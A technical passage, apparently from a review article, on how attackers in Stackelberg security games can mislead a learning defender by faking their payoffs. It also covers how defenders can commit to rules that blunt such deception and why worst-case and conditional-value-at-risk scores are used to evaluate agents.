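The decision rule treats q as fixed, but an attacker who knows the rule can try to change q. In the three-target game, the attacker succeeds about 67% of the time if the defender guesses the goal correctly, and 82% of the time if the defender prepares for the worst. This attacker would therefore like to appear to want to maximize the defender's loss. It can do so by attacking target 1 instead of target 3, which lowers its chance of success by only half a percentage point when the guard's time is divided almost equally.

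Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) prove in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that when the defender in a security game learns the attacker's payoffs by watching how the attacker responds, the attacker can always do as well as possible by misleading the defender into playing a strategy designed for the worst case. The defender then gains nothing from the learning, because it could have found that strategy without any information about the attacker.

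In one example, a single guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender values each at 1, but the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. If the attacker responds honestly, the defender learns to guard A three-quarters of the time, and the attacker gets 3/4 on average. If the attacker acts as if it valued both equally, the defender learns to guard each half the time. The attacker keeps attacking A and gets 3/2 on average, while the defender's average loss doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes a similar trick, in which one type of poacher profits by imitating another.

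The defender can make pretending less attractive by committing in advance to a rule for using what it learns. For example, it could guard B only 49% of the time whenever the attacker seems to value the targets equally. An attacker who really valued them equally would then attack B. An impostor has to attack B too, and gets only about 1/2, which is less than it would have got by being honest. This works only if the attacker has to keep pretending. Gan and colleagues don't model an attacker who stops pretending once the defender has settled on a strategy.

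Attackers can also pretend to be more predictable than they are. One version of Damer and Gini's method increases the safety margin after good results, so that the defender mostly risks what it has already gained. They tested it against an opponent who watched for 50 rounds and then began to best-respond. By then the defender had a large margin and high confidence in its prediction, so it adjusted slowly. A patient attacker could do the same thing to deceive the defender, although this opponent wasn't trying to.

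### The worst case as a measurement

An attacker can't change a model's worst-case score by pretending to have a different goal, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about attackers. The score is therefore useful even to a developer who trains for a narrower goal. Developers can also use it to compare models trained on different guesses about the attacker's goal.

A defense's score depends on how well the search finds the worst attacker. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defenses for agents that learn by trial and error against 432 versions of one learned attack, while earlier studies used as few as 30. The versions that did the most damage to one defense often failed against the others, so testing against a small set of attackers can make a weak defense look strong.

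The same paper warns that judging agents only by their worst result can be "overly conservative" in less critical settings. It also reports the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst results, such as the worst 10%. A very small share gives a value close to the worst-case score, and a share of 100% gives the ordinary average. An operator can choose the share according to how much damage a failure would do, which is usually easier to estimate than what an attacker wants.
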